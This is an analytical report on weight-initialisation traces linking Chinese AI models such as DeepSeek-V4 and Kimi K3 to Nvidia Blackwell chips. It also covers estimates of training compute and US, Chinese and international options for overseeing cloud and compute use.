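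DePue therefore also ran PyTorch on real chips. A Hopper H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, and a Blackwell B300 could not, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit and came close on another 16, while the H100 reproduced none. A rented GB200 matched all 13 surviving rows that he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

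Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DeepSeek also used the same seed for V3 and V4-Flash, and that changing it by one eliminated the match. Finding the same seed in two models released 16 months apart makes a coincidence even less likely.

The only other explanation DePue found involves AMD's MI300X, which the United States also restricts. This chip has 304 cores, and he confirmed that switching on only 148 or 152 of them reproduces the Blackwell layouts. AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes give slightly different results for the same calculation, so he checked 377 values in V4-Flash where they disagree. The Nvidia result matched 363 of them, and the AMD result matched none. The same test was inconclusive for the other five models, but AMD chips are an unlikely explanation for those too, because a developer would have had to disable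 about half the cores across a whole cluster for no obvious reason.

DePue also checked his method against 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched every disclosure. The check is weaker evidence if most of the 24 were trained on Hopper chips, because a method that always gave "Hopper" as its result would also have matched most of them. At least one was a Blackwell model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Nvidia had disclosed using the GB200 for one phase of its training, and DePue's method found 152 cores.

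### Which models match which chips?

The four developers with Blackwell matches are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba.

| Developer | Last model matching Hopper | Models matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | V4-Flash (B200 or B300) and V4-Pro (GB200 or GB300), April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026, and K3.1-Pro, November 2026 (both GB200 or GB300) |
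| MiniMax | M2.7, April 2026 | M3, June 2026 (B200 or B300) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 (GB200 or GB300) |

These six models probably came from five pre-training runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and seems to be K3 with more post-training. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, from about six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights plus a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* describes most of the models as products of both chip generations, but Unemployment Labs reports only one mixed case, K2.7-Code.

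The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, StepFun and the phone maker Xiaomi all match Nvidia's Hopper chips. An H100 rented in Malaysia, a smuggled H200 and an H800 bought in 2023 all leave the same trace, so the match doesn't show whether the developers trained on chips bought lawfully before the controls tightened.

DePue found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which fits the company's claim that it used other chips. But he found none in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash either, so a missing trace is only weak evidence that a model was trained on other chips. The method also works only on published weights, so it can't be used on models like Seed2.0, which ByteDance offers only as a service, even though ByteDance has some of the largest reported leases of Blackwells abroad.

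### From starting values to training

The traces identify the chip that created a model's starting values, which may not be the chip that trained it. Developers normally create these values at the start of training, on the same machines, so it is reasonable to infer that Blackwells did at least some of the training. But a developer can save the values and load them onto another cluster, or switch clusters partway through a run. The traces in V4-Flash are therefore consistent with Huawei's statement that its chips did part of the training.

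The weights also don't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. The number of chips doesn't narrow down the location either. DePue's best estimates for the five runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, and that about two million advanced chips entered China by disguised routes. Both totals include older chips, but each is large enough that it could plausibly have covered the five runs.

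Developers can easily avoid leaving such traces in future. They could create the starting values on a server's general-purpose processor, so that the values don't reflect a GPU's layout, or overwrite the unused rows before publishing. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the American official who alleged that DeepSeek had used Blackwells also expected it to remove technical traces of them before release. Whether or not DeepSeek tried to do so, these traces remained in the published weights.

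### Has anyone repeated the analysis?

No outside group is known to have repeated all of the tests on physical chips. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he hasn't named them. Both companies compete with the Chinese developers and have an interest in stricter controls, so confirmation from named academics would be more persuasive.

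Accounts differ on how easily others can check the work. Soha reports that the code is public, while Kasanmascheff writes that reviewers can get the scripts and test data on request. Soha also cites a New Runtime analysis, which found on 14 November that the public files covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro. None of the companies had commented in the sources reviewed for The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

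The evidence for V4-Pro is weaker than for V4-Flash. DePue reports no test of V4-Pro on a physical Blackwell and couldn't fully exclude AMD chips. Outsiders also didn't yet have the files to check his result. But the statistical match is strong, and it would be odd for DeepSeek to have started the smaller model on Blackwells and its flagship on half-disabled AMD chips.

### The size of the V4-Pro run

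We can estimate training compute without any traces in the weights. The usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) gives 32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and "32T+" for the two models together. Using 32 trillion for V4-Pro would lower the estimate to 9.4 × 10²⁴, a difference too small to matter here.

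Turning operations into chips requires two assumptions, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. A Blackwell peaks at about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. If the training uses 35 per cent of that, the rate DePue assumes, one chip performs 6.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. V4-Pro then needs about 143,000 chip-days, and DeepSeek could have spread these over more chips or more time:

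| Length of run | Chips at 20% of peak | Chips at 35% | Chips at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8,300 | 4,800 | 3,300 |
| 60 days | 4,200 | 2,400 | 1,700 |
| 90 days | 2,800 | 1,600 | 1,100 |

DePue assumes a run of two to three months, which gives 1,600 to 2,400 chips in this table. His own best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500, with a wider range of 750 to 6,000.

An estimate based on DeepSeek's V3 training run gives a similar answer. DeepSeek got about 340 trillion useful operations a second from each H800 in that run. *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, puts a B200's training speed at roughly 2.5 times that of an H200, which does arithmetic as fast as an H800. At that ratio, about 2,200 Blackwells would finish training V4-Pro in 60 days.

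DePue points out that his method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and that DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. His assumptions fit that run very well, since DeepSeek reached almost exactly 35 per cent of an H800's 16-bit peak speed and trained for just under two months. But the match doesn't show that the same assumptions fit V4, which DeepSeek may have trained with higher or lower efficiency, or in less time.

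His estimates for the five runs are below. The operation counts for DeepSeek's models are calculated from the models' size and the amount of training text. The other counts are calculated from his chip estimates at the speed above, so they are only as accurate as those estimates.

| Model | Blackwells, best estimate | Wider range | Pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
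| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | about 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | about 7 × 10²⁴ |

The V4-Flash estimate looks high. DePue assumes a run of six to eight weeks, but the same arithmetic gives only about 650 to 870 chips for a run of that length. He may have allowed for lower efficiency or other work.

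Other accounts of his analysis give larger numbers. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* lists 3,000 chips for V4-Pro, 4,500 for K3 and about 12,000 for all five runs. These figures probably come from a different version of the report, which DePue revised on the day he published it. According to The Vanguard, he says he isn't confident in his chip counts. His identification of the chip type doesn't depend on those counts.

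### Are 2,300 Blackwells enough to train a frontier model?

Tan's view that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are orders of magnitude too few can be tested against a real run using the V4-Pro estimate. At 35 per cent of peak speed, those chips would complete V4-Pro's pre-training in 62 days, provided they were on one fast network and free for the whole period. Memory wouldn't be an obstacle, since V4-Pro takes up about 26 terabytes during training, which fewer than 200 chips could hold even if each had only the H200's 141 gigabytes.

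This conclusion depends on the size of the run, not on whether DePue is right about Blackwells. Tan's claim could be true only if DeepSeek had enormously understated its number of training tokens. A run 100 times larger would have required 3,300 trillion tokens, far more text than any developer is known to have used.

Tan doesn't show a calculation, and he may have had much larger runs in mind. "Orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, or 230,000 chips. That many Blackwells could perform about 10²⁷ operations in two months. The leading American developers don't publish the training compute of their newest models, so it is hard to say how many have done runs that large. Tan could be right about runs of that size, but a few thousand Blackwells are enough for the final run of a model like V4-Pro or K3.

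### The computing behind a final run

The estimate of 2,300 Blackwells leaves out earlier experiments, as DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 did, so a company with only that many chips would still struggle to develop V4-Pro from scratch. Some experiments have to be fairly large because a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. Developers also use chips to filter training text and test partly trained models.

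After pre-training V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models separately and then taught a single model to imitate ten of them, according to Kili Technology. Post-training took only 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, but probably a much larger share for V4, because the method was more elaborate.

A developer that kept 10,000 Blackwells busy for a year at the same speed would have 3.65 million chip-days. V4-Pro and V4-Flash together would use about 180,000 of them, or 5 per cent, leaving the rest for experiments, post-training and serving users. DeepSeek may have had far fewer Blackwells. The Information reported in December 2025 that it had acquired about 2,000, according to Kasanmascheff. That would have been just enough to pre-train both V4 models in three months, leaving experiments to older Hopper chips. But the two models match different Blackwell layouts, so if DePue's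 readings are right, DeepSeek must have had access to at least two kinds of machine.

DePue estimates the cost of the largest of the five clusters at $150 million to $200 million, assuming roughly $70,000 per chip. He thinks the developers have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled chips. That is plausible for the four companies together, because they do so much computing outside final runs, but less plausible for DeepSeek alone, which had only its founder's wealth to fund it when it trained V4. A developer that rents chips also doesn't have to pay the purchase price. At the $3.09 per chip-hour that Datasection charged for B200s, the 143,000 chip-days for V4-Pro would cost about $11 million.

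## What does the record imply for customer checks at cloud providers?

When a developer rents chips for a training run, the cloud company has a record of the sale that a government could ask to see. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States legally require cloud companies to verify who their largest customers are, record how much computing power they use, and report any customers that fit a profile the government considers high-risk.

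### The argument, premise by premise

Egan and Heim wrote about AI developers in general. Applied to Chinese developers, their argument needs five premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a large cluster.
2. Most developers can't practically build their own data centres, so they rent.
3. Most of the companies they rent from are American, so US law binds them.
4. The provider can tell who the customer is and how much computing it uses.
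5. The provider can cut the customer off.

Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and Egan and Heim point out that providers can convert these into a number of operations without looking at a customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and other co-authors, develops the idea and treats providers as record keepers for governments and enforcers of their rules. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Heim's group rated the use of providers' existing data "highly feasible". It also cites tests in which software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

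| Premise | DeepSeek | Alibaba | MiniMax | Tencent's leases abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a large cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trains there |
| Rents the chips | Apparently not | Not at home; reportedly in Southeast Asia | Yes | Yes |
| Provider is American | No provider | Not at home; unknown abroad | Not Alibaba; others unknown | No, Japanese and British |
| Provider can recognise customer and use | No provider | At home, it is the same group | Yes | Customer yes, use uncertain |
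| Provider can cut it off | No provider | Only abroad | Yes | Yes |

For DeepSeek the argument fails at renting, unless it trained V4 in someone else's data centre abroad.

Egan and Heim recognised that customer checks miss companies that, like Alibaba, train models on their own machines. They suggested that large technology companies might keep the same records on their own training as on their customers', but left the question to further research. An American law could require this of Google, but not of Alibaba's data centres in mainland China.

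MiniMax's best-documented provider, Alibaba Cloud, is under the Chinese government's authority. But MiniMax also rents computing capacity abroad and may well have trained M3 there, since the model's weights show signs that Blackwell chips were used.

Tencent's leases satisfy most of the premises, except that the remaining known operators aren't American. But nobody has shown that Tencent trains frontier models on the chips it leases.

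Customer checks also depend on an honest provider. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, on suspicion of diverting restricted chips. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024 and inspected its site, and a criminal investigation followed in 2025. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Commerce put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That was at least 22 months after the inquiry began, whereas a training run like V4-Pro's takes two or three months.

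### US rules before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to what Egan and Heim had recommended. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final version.

BIS tried a broader approach in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including a control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

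BIS also had the simpler option of attaching conditions to its chip export licences, such as barring the buyer from renting the chips to Chinese companies. Tan notes that BIS had this authority for foreign data centres but historically did not use it.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries can try to buy chips as well as rent them. Stan reports that American officials spent months examining whether companies had used a loophole to ship chips to such subsidiaries. A US memo in May 2026 apparently reaffirmed the existing restrictions. Those restrictions concern who acquires the chips, so reaffirming them would not by itself stop a subsidiary from renting.

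Congress has considered a more general power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it regulates exports. The cloud industry had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. According to Tan, the bill would also cover data centres inside the United States.

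The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. On 1 December Lau and colleagues described a push to put chip controls into the annual defence bill instead. One candidate, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Bills lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

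### How the November rule works

The rule BIS published in November 2026 is a customer check that runs through the seller of the chips:

1. Before shipping advanced chips to a foreign data centre, the seller asks for the centre's records on its customers, including who owns them.
2. The seller works out how much computing power the centre offers to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
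3. If the total exceeds 12 million TPP, the seller needs a licence, and BIS decides case by case.
4. If the centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew the chips were for a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
5. If the centre later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, whoever makes that change needs a licence too.

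National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) translates the limit into 334 B200s or 223 B300s. According to the article, the count covers data centres linked over a network and access through an intermediary, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the limit by renting from a reseller. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is required when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

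The limit is low enough that 334 B200s, running at 35 per cent of peak speed, would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro. Even the 500 to 600 Blackwells that Unemployment Labs estimates for MiniMax-M3 would exceed the limit.

Under this rule the operator no longer has to be American, because the United States claims authority over the chips wherever they are. The premise about American providers therefore matters much less, and China's dependence on Nvidia chips now matters for overseas clouds too. But the rule may be hard to enforce against some operators. Those that keep serving Chinese companies without a licence "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That threat is serious for companies planning to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for others.

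The rule also has a large gap. Because it covers exports, it doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips installed in the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required checks on such customers.

The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

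BIS claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence for chips going to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. ByteDance's planned share of Aolani's capacity, about 70 per cent, would exceed that threshold. Tencent's share of Nscale's Indonesian site is nearly half, which would fall just below it. Many companies had believed such leases were legal, and a court may agree with them.

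### Which government could reach which developer?

| Training | US rule | Host country's rule | Chinese rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek on its own chips in China | Only when someone sells it American chips | China is the host | Yes |
| Alibaba on its own chips in China | Only when someone sells it American chips | China is the host | Yes |
| MiniMax on Alibaba Cloud in China | Only when someone sells Alibaba American chips | China is the host | Yes |
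| Alibaba or MiniMax on leased chips abroad | Yes, above the limit | Yes | Only through the Chinese company |
| Tencent in Japan, Australia or Indonesia | Yes, above the limit | Yes | Only through the Chinese company |

A host country's rule would have the advantage over the American one of covering data centres whatever chips they use. If Indonesia required every data centre on its soil to name its largest tenants, the rule would still apply after a switch from Nvidia to Huawei. But Indonesia would lose business if tenants left, and it has less reason than Washington to want the information.

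A government can also regulate the finished model, as the European Union does. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they trained them. The Act can cover DeepSeek even though DeepSeek owns its chips. But regulators rely on the developer's own figure for training compute, and Ansari points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check it.

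### V4-Pro and the two thresholds

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The revoked American order of 2023 used 10²⁶, which Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny. The estimates for large Chinese runs compare as follows:

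| Run | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen3, largest model | 48% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97% | 10% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 101% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | about 120% | 12% |
| ByteDance's three-month Hopper run | at most 250% | at most 25% |

Whether V4-Pro exceeds 10²⁵ depends on what regulators count, because the 97 per cent figure covers only pre-training. Post-training would push the total over the threshold if it took even 4 per cent as much computing, and it probably did, given DeepSeek's elaborate method. K3 could be on either side, since its figure comes from a very rough estimate of the number of chips.

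None of these runs comes near 10²⁶ operations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to that level because the largest runs keep growing. That change would exempt every model in the table, but ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia would reach the new threshold in about six weeks at 35 per cent of peak speed.

The 2023 order also had a test for clusters, which they met if they had fast links and a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 44,000 Blackwell chips, so even ByteDance's planned cluster would have been below the threshold. The November 2026 limit is more than 100 times lower.

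### How a provider could comply and still miss a capable model

A provider that honestly reports every customer whose training passes 10²⁵ operations could still miss a strong model, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power. LongCat-2.0 came close to the frontier in programming with almost exactly 10²⁵ operations. A somewhat more efficient successor could match it and stay below the threshold.

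A developer can also reduce the computing that a cloud provider records by building on someone else's model. A provider hosting Shanghai AI Laboratory's further training of Qwen3 would have recorded computing equal to only 8 per cent of the threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, has a similar effect. The White House has accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build K3.

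Splitting the work between providers is even easier. A developer could pre-train at one provider with 7 × 10²⁴ operations and do 4 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning at another, so neither would see a run above 10²⁵ even though the total exceeds it. Egan and Heim want providers to work together to prevent this, but that would be difficult for competitors in different countries and impossible if the developer does half the work on its own chips.

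Providers count chip-hours, and to convert these to operations for even a single customer, they have to guess how efficiently the customer used the chips. A customer that rents 2,300 Blackwells for 62 days and runs them at 35 per cent of peak speed performs 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A provider that assumed full speed would report 2.8 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

Regulators could lower the threshold to catch more of these cases, but they would soon receive reports about customers who are only running chatbots. At 35 per cent of peak speed, a customer with 1,000 Blackwell chips passes 10²⁴ operations in 15 days, even if it only serves users. The November rule avoids the conversion problem by counting the chips' peak speed instead of the operations they performed. It has the same difficulty with inference, because it treats inference mostly like training, with one notable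 exception for systems that only recommend products or content.

### Would checks bind, or would training move?

One reason to think customer checks would constrain Chinese developers is that AI chips are scarce in China. Chinese designers can't meet domestic demand in 2026, and developers have gone to great trouble and expense to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Around the time of the November rule, Alibaba warned that it might cut its data-centre target, and B300 rents rose in China while they fell elsewhere. That is what one would expect if Chinese customers were losing access, though a crackdown on smuggling was pushing up prices in China.

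However, customer checks could never have covered much of the training. DeepSeek has its own clusters, Alibaba trains on its own cloud, and Meituan has apparently pre-trained a near-frontier model on Huawei chips. Some demand may also move to smuggled hardware. The Business Times reported that traders were stockpiling restricted chips even before the rule because they expected tighter enforcement.

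Both sides are partly right, but about different companies. The rule will probably hurt start-ups most in the next year or two, because they can't afford large clusters and are the least likely to get scarce Chinese chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent will lose capacity too, but they have the money to replace it, and Alibaba also has a chip designer. These large companies are the most able both to do very large training runs and to move them where outsiders can't observe them.

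The effect of customer checks depends heavily on whether a government uses them to monitor developers or to deny them access. Egan and Heim recommended monitoring with targeted limits and opposed a blanket ban, partly because a ban would push China to concentrate on its own capacity or find access elsewhere. A developer that only has to identify itself has little reason to give up good chips. But if BIS rejects most licence applications, developers will leave, and it will learn very little about what they train next.

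Tan makes a related argument that Chinese customers on American clouds may reveal to the US government what they are working on, because American surveillance law lets it collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This is a good reason to hesitate before expelling them from data centres in the United States, but a weaker objection to the November rule, since most of the known leases are with non-American operators.

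Host countries have their own objections to checks, which cost their data centres money, drive away customers and extend American authority over buildings on their soil. The November rule adds another objection because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies. A Malaysian operator now faces paperwork in its own country that a neighbouring American competitor can avoid. Tan warns that such operators may turn to Chinese chips. They can't yet buy many, because Chinese designers have few to spare for export.

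The argument that restrictions speed up Chinese chip development is the hardest to assess. Cutting off leases gives ByteDance and others more reason to buy Chinese chips and fix the software, which helps every later customer. But Beijing was already pushing companies towards Chinese chips, so the rule at most added to that pressure. More orders also won't quickly end the shortage of parts such as advanced memory.

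Supporters reply that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Tan adds that closing the cloud route would make export licences worth more in negotiations with Beijing, though he also notes the risk of retaliation. When Washington extended its controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended these measures for a year.

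### What can Beijing see?

Chinese authorities could probably get a better view of domestic training than any Western government has. Chinese clouds already make customers register under their real names. Officials approve imports of Nvidia chips, and their monitoring platform covers more than half of the country's AI computing capacity. They could also ask Alibaba what MiniMax is running on Alibaba's machines.

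The model-filing rules, in force since August 2023, add only limited oversight of training. A company files when it is ready to launch a model, usually after training is over. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, and they set no threshold for training compute. Belfield mentions a draft Chinese AI law that would tie scrutiny to compute, but the draft is not binding.

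Beijing has the means to identify a large training run while it is happening, but there is no public sign that it requires cloud providers to report one. It has less visibility into training runs abroad. It can question ByteDance about a cluster in Malaysia, but has no authority over the company that runs the cluster.

### What would international verification need?

Since neither government can see everything, a treaty limiting large training runs would need evidence that both could trust. Belfield sketches a system modelled on nuclear inspections. Each advanced chip would be numbered in an international registry, and inspectors would visit at random to confirm that the chips are where their owners say. Large data centres would submit usage reports. In one scheme he describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy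 with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

Countries would join because only members could import the best chips. That incentive would be weaker for China now than when Belfield wrote in 2024, because every Ascend and T-Head chip that can do serious training reduces what China would lose by being excluded. The registry would also have to include these chips.

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least ready. Providers' billing records are available today, but they omit computing done on a developer's own machines. There are no working prototypes of chips that keep a tamper-resistant count of their own operations. He cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began now, wide deployment would come around the middle of 2032 at the earliest, and the chips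 that developers already own would still lack the feature.

Electricity meters can help find large sites, but they can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing. A V4-Pro run on 2,500 Blackwells would draw about 5 megawatts, or roughly 0.02 per cent of China's data-centre capacity. Inspecting the biggest sites would be more practical, since China had only 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips in September 2026. But a smaller centre could easily hold 2,500 Blackwells.
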